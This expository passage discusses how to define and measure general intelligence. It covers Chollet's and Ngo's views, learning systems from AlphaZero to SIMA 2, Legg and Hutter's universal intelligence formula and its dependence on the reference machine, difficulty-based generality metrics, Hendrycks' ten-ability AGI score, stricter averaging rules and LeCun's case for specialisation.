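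High skill reveals intelligence in people because they have to learn the skill. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have used a more general ability to learn it. This inference can fail for a machine that acquired its skill in another way. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. OpenAI Five could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

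Testing a system on more tasks does not solve the problem if its developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare it for each one. Chollet therefore wants tests whose tasks are new to both the system and its developers.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Defining intelligence as prediction and steering supports that doubt. Two systems that run identical factories equally well are equally good at steering them today, even if one learned the job in a week and the other in ten years. The difference in learning speed will matter only when the factories have to make something new. A system that learns very efficiently but has not learned anything yet does not steer anything. Breadth therefore covers both the domains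 a system has mastered and those it could still learn.

### Training on each task or generalising from a few

Chollet focuses on measurement, while *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) contrasts two ways of building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. In the generalisation-based approach, a system draws on its experience of other tasks to handle new ones with little or no training on them. Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, which is a general technology but still required engineers to design a separate device for each use.

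His examples of the task-based approach are programs that play Go, StarCraft and Dota. For the other approach, he cites the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Developers trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of a text, and it then achieved record results on many other language tasks without further training. Similarly, evolution and childhood prepared people for tasks very unlike most modern jobs, and adults reuse the resulting skills at work.

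Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data are plentiful. He thought it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the alternative did, and that it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He gives running a company as an example of a job that would be hard to automate this way. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches, and each of these depends on the company's culture, its competitors, its government and how they will all change. Nobody can simulate all of that billions of times for training, and there are too few real chief executives to learn from. An AI system would have to develop planning and learning skills on other tasks with more data, then apply them to running the company.

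The two approaches are ends of a spectrum, partly because people choose where one task stops and the next begins. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, but Ngo points out that human opponents play in a different style. If playing against people counts as a separate task, AlphaZero generalised to it; otherwise, it did what its training had prepared it to do.

Chollet and Ngo can also disagree about a single system. GPT-3 fits Ngo's description of a generalising system because it could do tasks its developers had not trained it for. But it had first processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and under Chollet's definition that experience would count against it.

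### A general method and a general system

The word "general" can describe either a learning method or the trained system it produces. AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3 are famous examples of generality in the first sense.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training then adjusts the network's estimates to better match the search's choices and the final result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied this procedure to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the number of legal moves.

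AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating its practice games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first to show that a program could be both general and strong.

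However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The shogi network started from random play and used nothing that the chess network had learned. Each trained network could play only one game, so it was as narrow as Stockfish.

MuZero went further than AlphaZero by doing without the rules. It learned its own model to work out what would follow each move, while AlphaZero used a perfect simulator. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues report that MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned 57 Atari video games. Its median Atari score was 2,041%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. It still scored below the human in six games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored no points and the human scored 4,753.

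MuZero had a separate training run for each Atari game, with 8 chips for learning and 32 for playing. Each run used 20 billion frames of experience, or more than ten years of continuous play. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) distinguish using the same network design for many tasks from using a single network with the same weights for all of them. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They note that MuZero's board-game players, like most such systems, had different weights for each task.

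*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) applies a single method, DreamerV3, to more than 150 tasks in eight domains, from controlling simulated robots to playing *Minecraft*. One network predicts the consequences of possible actions, a second estimates how good those consequences are, and a third learns from the predicted results which actions to choose.

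Much of the work on DreamerV3 went into making the same settings suit every domain. Sensor readings, for example, might be around 1 in one task and around 1,000 in another, and large values can disrupt training. DreamerV3 replaces a reading *x* with sign(*x*) × ln(|*x*| + 1), which keeps large values from dominating while preserving small differences. A reading of 1 becomes 0.69, and a reading of 1,000 becomes 6.91.

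In *Minecraft*, a player who wants a diamond must first gather materials and make a series of tools. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 agents in the game without human examples, and all of them found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes to get one, not counting the time spent learning the game. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that DreamerV3 completes the diamond task only occasionally. Both findings can be true, because an agent can find diamonds during training and still fail in most games.

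Here too, each agent trained separately on its own graphics processor. Hafner and colleagues name a single world model across domains as a goal for future research.

A general method saves engineers a lot of work, but someone still has to notice a new domain, connect the program to it, define success and start the training. If we count those people as part of the system, the system is very general, just as Deep Blue and its makers together could do much more than play chess. The supplement calls the algorithms behind AlphaGo more general than Deep Blue because versions of them also learned chess and Atari games. The algorithms are more general, but no single trained network could play all of these games.

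### One set of weights for many tasks

DeepMind's Gato used a single set of weights for many different tasks. Reed and colleagues converted text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into one kind of sequence, and trained a network with 1.2 billion weights to predict the next piece of text or the next action, much as developers train a language model. Most of the training examples came from programs that were each expert at one task. The trained network could caption a photograph, play an Atari game or stack blocks with a real robot arm, and the context determined which kind of output it produced.

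Reed and colleagues tested Gato on 604 control tasks. On more than 450 of them, it scored at least halfway from random play to the expert's score. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games. A network of the same design and size that trained only on Atari reached that score on 44 of 51 games, so training on a wider range of tasks left Gato less skilled at Atari. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network might close the gap. Gato could also hold a conversation, though its replies were often superficial or wrong.

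To see whether Gato could learn something new, they kept four tasks out of its training. Ideally it would have learned each one by watching a demonstration, but its memory was too short, so they had to adjust the weights with further training. They used a smaller version of Gato for this experiment, and the results were mixed:

- When the task was to swing up and balance a pole, or to assemble an object in simulation, earlier training on all the other data gave the best results.
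- When the task was to collect apples in a three-dimensional world, practice in that world was enough, and data from other environments added nothing. Training on ordinary images and text did help.
- In the Atari game *Boxing*, no earlier training helped, and a network that started from random weights seemed to do better. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looked too different from everything else.

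The clearest transfer came from the robot arm. Gato's training data had shown the arm stacking only red blocks on blue ones. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took less than three hours, and added some simulated ones. After training on these, the full-sized Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network that learned from the blue-on-green data alone succeeded once in 200 attempts.

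Three years later, *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described Gato as the system trained on the most diverse set of such tasks. By then, many builders of general agents started with a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, then taught it to act. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such model that moves objects, navigates, plays video games and operates on-screen interfaces. In simulated home scenes it had not seen before, it succeeded in 83% of attempts to pick up an object.

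Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is built on a version of the company's Gemini model. It sees only a game's screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent was trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, then tested in other games. One test used 50 combat, mining and crafting tasks in *Minecraft*. The agent completed some non-trivial tasks in unfamiliar environments. It also learned new skills there without human demonstrations, by practising tasks that Gemini set and scored.

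These are better tests of carrying knowledge into a new setting than Gato's were, but the settings were not wholly new. Gemini had already learned about *Minecraft* from its general training. Another test, the Viking survival game ASKA, involves gathering, crafting and building, as the training games did. Learning a new domain can also damage old abilities. The SIMA team found it had to mix ordinary training data with the gameplay data to preserve Gemini's reasoning and conversation.

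| System | What one trained network could do | What a new task required |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | Play chess, shogi or Go, but only one of them | A new network, starting from random play |
| MuZero (2019) | Play one board game or one Atari game | A new network, which could learn without the rules |
| Gato (2022) | 604 control tasks, over 450 of them at half the expert's score or better | Further training on examples, with mixed results |
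| DreamerV3 (2023) | One task out of more than 150 | A new agent with the same settings |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | Follow instructions in ten training environments | Sometimes no further training, since it could do some tasks in unfamiliar environments |

A system can store what it learns outside its weights. *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra built up a collection of skills for controlling robots. The researchers then froze the collection, gave it to five other models, and also tested it on types of robot that Astra hadn't learned from. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well with it as Astra had. Results varied more among the other models, so the value of the stored skills depended on the model that used them.

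### Neither human-level nor unlimited

Generality does not require human-level ability, but the two are easy to confuse because humans are the most familiar example of a general intelligence. A system might be able to learn an enormous variety of unfamiliar subjects and still be worse than most people at each of them. An artificial system could also be a broad learner while lacking all the specialised abilities that evolution gave people, such as walking, throwing and reading other people's intentions.

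Even a general system cannot solve every problem. A cryptographic hash function turns a string of data into a short code. Anyone can quickly compute the code from the string, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards. Suppose a programmer picks 256 random bits, publishes their code under a standard function called SHA-256, and writes a one-line program that prints the original bits. That program solves the problem of recovering the bits from the code. A far more capable mind that could not see the program would have to try strings one at a time, unless it found a weakness in the function. There are more than 10⁷⁷ possible strings, so trying them all at a billion billion a second would take about 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe.

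If the baseline is random guessing, the program's answer represents 256 bits of optimisation power, far more than the ten bits for beating Carlsen in an amateur's place. So a trivial program can beat any general system at some problem. But the program can only print one string, while people who cannot reverse the code can learn other tasks, such as flying aeroplanes.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. Taken literally, this is too strict, because no physical system will ever have enough time to reverse the code by search. It is also too lenient, because a program that tried every possibility would pass if it had unlimited time. A useful definition has to account for how much time and experience the learning takes, as Chollet's does.

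Generality therefore comes in degrees, and Chollet describes several. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position does not generalise, because no position can be new to it. A classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs generalises within one task. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would generalise across a broad family of tasks. People generalise further, to new tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have done before. Chollet adds that a system is general only relative to some scope of tasks, and he uses the human scope as his reference. Some critics conclude that even people are not really general, because their scope is limited too.

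According to the supplement, nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. A human is clearly more general than a fruit fly, but it is harder to rank Gato, which could do hundreds of tasks but struggled to add some new ones, against a system that can do only a dozen but learns each new one in an afternoon. The ranking depends on which tasks we count and how much weight we give to present abilities versus learning.

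## Ways of scoring breadth

According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one intelligence is more general than another if it predicts and steers well in more kinds of environment and copes with more kinds of challenge. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is not a formal definition, because they cannot quantify environments or challenges. By Chen's standards this is a weakness, since a definition that relies on a word such as "broad" lets readers interpret it as they please. Other researchers have proposed formulas that replace the vague word with a number, but anyone using them must first decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

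### Adding up every environment

A footnote in the supplement refers to the most ambitious of these formulas, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that definition into a sum over every environment a computer could simulate.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a game in which a player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. The agent always aims to collect reward, but what earns reward differs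 between environments, so the framework can represent almost any game, problem or test.

An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
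- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to be written for some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. It amounts to a choice of programming language.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
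- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, but its fifth term is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler ones more weight.

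The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which is different from how hard it is. A complex environment can be trivially easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

A specialist scores badly under this formula. Deep Blue gets a very high reward in the chess environment, but chess takes many bits to describe, so that environment has little weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learning program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards. The program repeats whatever has worked best in the same situation nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. They argue that it would outscore Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments. They also point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess,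 while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. LessWrong's *Intelligence* connects this measure with Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also ranks Kasparov above Deep Blue.

The formula counts learning as well as present skill, because an agent starts each environment without knowing which one it is in, but it ignores the resources the agent uses. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, weighs every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, and no computer could run it. Nobody can compute K exactly either, so the formula is a definition and not a test. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by trying an agent in randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) attempted to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter did not know how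 a human would score, but they thought people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

### How a change of language reverses a ranking

A toy case with four environments shows how much scores depend on the reference machine. A specialist scores 1 in environment D and 0 elsewhere. A generalist scores 0.5 in A, B and C, and 0 in D. In the first language, A, B, C and D have complexities of 2, 3, 4 and 10 bits.

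| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Complexity and weight, first language | Complexity and weight, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 4 bits, 1/16 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 10 bits, 1/1024 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

In the first language, the specialist's total is 1/1024, or about 0.001. The generalist's is 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16), or about 0.219, which is 224 times as much. In the second language, the same specialist gets 0.5 and the same generalist gets about 0.109.

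In the second language, the single digit 1 is a complete program for environment D, and any program that begins with 0 runs the remaining digits as the first language would. The shortest program for every other environment is therefore one bit longer than in the first language, but the second language can still describe everything the first could.

In this case, switching languages can change a complexity by up to nine bits, and therefore a weight by up to a factor of 512, which is more than enough to reverse the ranking. Mathematicians often treat the choice of language as harmless because it changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents could depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

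In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score, and concluded that the score is "entirely subjective". For any policy that a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Another reference machine gives AIXI a score close to 0 while other agents can score close to 1. To construct it, they define an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the same as AIXI's, and full reward forever if it is different. They then give this environment almost all the weight.

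Pure prediction avoids this problem. A predictor sees what happens whether or not it guessed correctly, so starting with a bad language adds only a limited number of errors. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of what it does. Leike and Hutter imagine an AIXI whose language gives great weight to an environment in which any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as it expects a little reward from the policy, this AIXI never departs from it, and so never learns that departing would not have had that result.

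Comparing agents environment by environment, without weights, also fails to rank them. Under this comparison, one agent is better than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is better than another in this sense when all computable environments are included. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment gives full reward for the first agent's choice at the point where their actions first differ, and no reward for the second's.

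These results show that some reference machines give absurd rankings, but not that every sensible machine does. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a good account of which machines are natural. One attempt sought a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to allow only languages with a short translation to and from some standard language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes, as Leike and Hutter had, that this only moves the choice to the standard language. Some critics go further and argue that any weighting would be arbitrary.

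### Success as tasks get harder

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) use a set of tasks instead of trying to cover every environment. They arrange the tasks by difficulty and look at how a system's success rate falls as the tasks get harder. From that curve they calculate separate numbers for capability and generality.

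Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve, ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*. A fully general system, in their sense, solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, so its curve is a single step. They measure how far a real curve departs from a step with a quantity called spread,

S = √(2∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²),

and define generality as 1/S. A perfect step has a spread of zero and therefore infinite generality. They also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1.

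Suppose that a test has difficulties from 0 to 10, and that three systems each solve half of it in different ways.

| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Patchy | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Inverted | Only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

An ordinary average would give all three the same score. The patchy system might solve every task in two of four subjects and none in the others. An examiner who knew the tasks' difficulties but not their subjects could still tell from the system's failures on easy tasks that it had gaps in its abilities.

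The researchers applied the measure to people, animals and machines. They compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on a test of continuing letter series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed on easy series with a different pattern. The more capable people also tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36. On a maze test with 496 people, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated, at 0.03.

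In another benchmark, based on simple learning environments, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that machines were more general than humans and had similar capability. In an object-recognition test, humans scored highest on both capability and generality, ahead of macaques and six neural networks, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.92. The researchers warn that the test's narrow range of difficulties may have produced this correlation.

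Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want AI researchers to evaluate generality instead of trying to measure intelligence. They define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, but note that an average cannot distinguish a system that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest. They therefore adopt the 2021 measure, but with a different formula for spread, which measures how far the solved tasks lie from their own average difficulty. This formula gives the steady and inverted systems in the table both a spread of about 3.2, so, unlike the original formula, it fails to make the distinction they wanted.

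If generality is scored separately from capability, a system that can do a very wide range of simple things but nothing hard would get the maximum score for generality. Generality in this sense is therefore only part of breadth, which also requires performing well.

The measure covers only the tasks in the test. If all the tasks were chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved every one up to some difficulty and none beyond, it would count as perfectly general. To detect breadth across domains, the test has to include tasks from many domains and rate them all on one scale of difficulty.

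Researchers also have to choose the difficulty scale. They can base it on features of the task, such as how many smells a rat has to remember, or on how many members of some population succeed, in which case the result depends on the population. Stretching the scale can change which system scores higher, even if the order of difficulties stays the same. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has a capability of 5, and one that solves half of everything up to difficulty 9 has 4.5. If we square all the difficulties, the capabilities become 25 and 40.5, and the second system moves ahead.

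### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) chooses its tasks using people as the standard. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It adapts its list of ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

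| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, spelling | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
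| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising, reasoning about and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

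GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. A typical storage question is what a grocery list contained earlier or how a novel draft from the day before ended. GPT-5 also scored zero on avoiding invented facts, which accounts for 4 of the 10 points for retrieval.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they do not supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so developers cannot simply train a model on the answers. However, two graders may reach different totals.

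Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are also a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still get nine points for speed, although it is doubtful that a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. On the LAPITHS scale, a system with full marks for every cognitive ability and none for sensing and movement would score 0.5 out of 1.

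It is also unclear how much credit a system should get for working around a weakness. A model that cannot store memories can reread a long record of its work, and one that recalls facts badly can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. They are right that rereading everything comes to require a lot of computation and breaks down over weeks of work. But if we define intelligence by prediction and steering, a workaround counts for as much as it achieves. A system that reliably steers a month-long project with the help of written notes gets credit for doing so, even if its memory is poor.

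The published scores are out of date because models have improved a lot since GPT-5. An archived copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' website from August 2026 still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used their table in November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Anthropic's newest models are "almost" AGI and that their remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. He defines AGI differently, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, so his verdict cannot be converted into a percentage on the 2025 scale.

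One point may take far more work to gain than another, so a score of 57% also doesn't mean that 57% of the work was done. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the advances that might close the gaps into ordinary incremental research, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and changes as large as the arrival of pretrained transformers, the design behind today's language models.

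### Averages that penalise gaps

Adding up ten scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this rewards specialists, and proposes stricter averages. They belong to a family called generalised means. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the mean with exponent *p* is

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. The lower *p* is, the more a weak score lowers the result.

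The table applies four of these rules to three imaginary systems with scores in five domains.

| Rule | One 100 and four 5s | Five 20s | Four 100s and one 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24 | 20 | 80 |
| Geometric mean | 9.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 6.2 | 20 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 20 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the system with one brilliant skill above the one with five modest skills, by 24 to 20. The geometric mean reverses the order, with scores of about 9 and 20, which seems right for a measure of breadth. The last column shows that a rule can be too strict. A system with full marks in four domains and zero in the fifth is surely broader than one that is poor at everything, but all three strict rules rank it last.

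The appropriate rule depends on how the domains combine in practice. Strict averages suit plans that would fail if any one piece of the necessary knowledge were missing, such as the plan to tire Lee Sedol with a night-time phone call. If a firm wants a system to translate letters and check accounts as separate tasks, it can use one skill without the other, so the arithmetic mean better reflects what the firm gets.

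Fourati calculates the mean for every exponent *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results, rather than picking one exponent. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (The current version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper gives GPT-5 57%.) He supports the lower figures by noting that they are close to the models' results on two hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 got about 10% and 18% on one, and GPT-4 got about 6% on the other. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and three matches could easily be chance.

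Zeros are a more serious difficulty. Since GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, its geometric mean should also be 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with one millionth, and reports a geometric mean of 16%. That figure depends largely on the replacement value, and no test could tell us which value is correct. On the ten published scores, replacing zeros with one hundredth of full marks gives 39%, one millionth gives 15%, and one billionth gives 8%.

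The strict averages also rise sharply when the weakest ability improves slightly. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage instead of zero. On the published scores, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean, with his floor, from 15% to 54%. He considers such jumps a merit because fixing a bottleneck can improve everything that depends on it. That is sometimes true, but the formula would produce the same jump if the weakest ability were one that little else depends on, such as musical judgment.

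A strict average such as the geometric mean also depends heavily on where the examiner happens to draw the boundaries between abilities. General knowledge has five parts, and GPT-4 got full marks in four of them and none in culture. Fourati calculates that GPT-4's overall score for general knowledge is 80% with the arithmetic mean and 6.3% with the geometric mean. If an examiner had merged culture with history, the combined part would have scored above zero and the geometric mean would have been much higher.

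Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. The choice of average matters only for comparing systems that fall short of 100%, since every one of these rules requires full marks in everything to reach 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition in this way, as a demand for parity across the whole profile.

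### What a comparison has to state

The result also depends on how the system takes the test, even when the tasks and the formula are fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Software called a harness connects the model to the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Constantin (2026) credits the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Both scores are genuine, but they belong to different systems, because only the second harness let the model keep its reasoning between moves.

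Someone who claims that one system is broader than another therefore has to say which tasks they counted, how they weighted them and how they combined the results. If the comparison uses difficulty, they have to say how they measured it. They should also describe each system's tools, memory and practice, and say whether the tasks tested existing skills or, as Chollet would prefer, the learning of new ones.

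Some rankings stay the same under almost any choice of weights or averaging rule. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so no set of weights, and no average in the table of rules, can put GPT-4 ahead. Such an advantage is easy to check on a stated list of tasks, but Leike and Hutter proved that nobody can establish one over all computable environments. When each system does better on some tasks, as the specialist and the generalist did in the toy case, the ranking depends on the weights, and whoever chose them needs to explain why some tasks should count for more than others.

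## The objection that no intelligence is general

Any ranking by breadth assumes that some systems are more general than others. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence. In February 2026, he and three co-authors published the full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They want AI researchers to give up generality as a goal and build specialised systems that learn quickly.

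### The case for specialisation

The argument begins with human abilities, which evolution shaped for survival in the physical world. As a result, people find it easy to walk and hard to play chess. For computers, chess is much easier than walking, a pattern that researchers call Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that people are good at the tasks their ancestors needed to do and mistake those tasks for the whole range of possible ones.

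An obvious reply is that people can also learn tasks they were not born to do, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player ever and who therefore shows how far human learning can go in chess. Yet computers play far better, and writing a program that can beat him is no longer especially difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people, who are bad at it. LeCun attributes this weakness to a lack of memory for exploring the tree of possible moves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

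The next premise is that finite resources favour specialists. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. In biology, a generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. In machine learning, training a system on one task can make it worse at another if the two compete for the same capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers designed and trained it for that task. They doubt that one system that had to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either.

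They conclude that artificial general intelligence is a poor goal. If it means doing every computable task well, no finite system could achieve it. If it means doing what people can do, they think the word "general" is wrong.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They leave open what makes a task useful, but mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria.

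This goal requires great breadth. A domain counts towards a system's breadth if the system can learn it, so a machine that could learn to outdo people at surgery, plumbing and law would be broader than any person. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is most similar to Chollet's, but they object to calling such an ability general and to using human performance as the benchmark.

Their measure is narrower than their definition because it covers only how fast a system learns, not the range of things it can learn. Suppose one program masters any new board game in an hour but can learn nothing else, while another can learn any human job but needs a month for each. The first learns faster, but only the second comes close to meeting the definition.

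They also expect a capable system to consist of specialised modules. A commenter on the 2014 essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* had similarly suggested that the nearest thing to general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module" that generates specialists. AlphaZero's training method generated specialists for board games, but engineers had to set up each run. If a system could recognise a new task and train its own specialist, the learner and its specialists together would be a general system.

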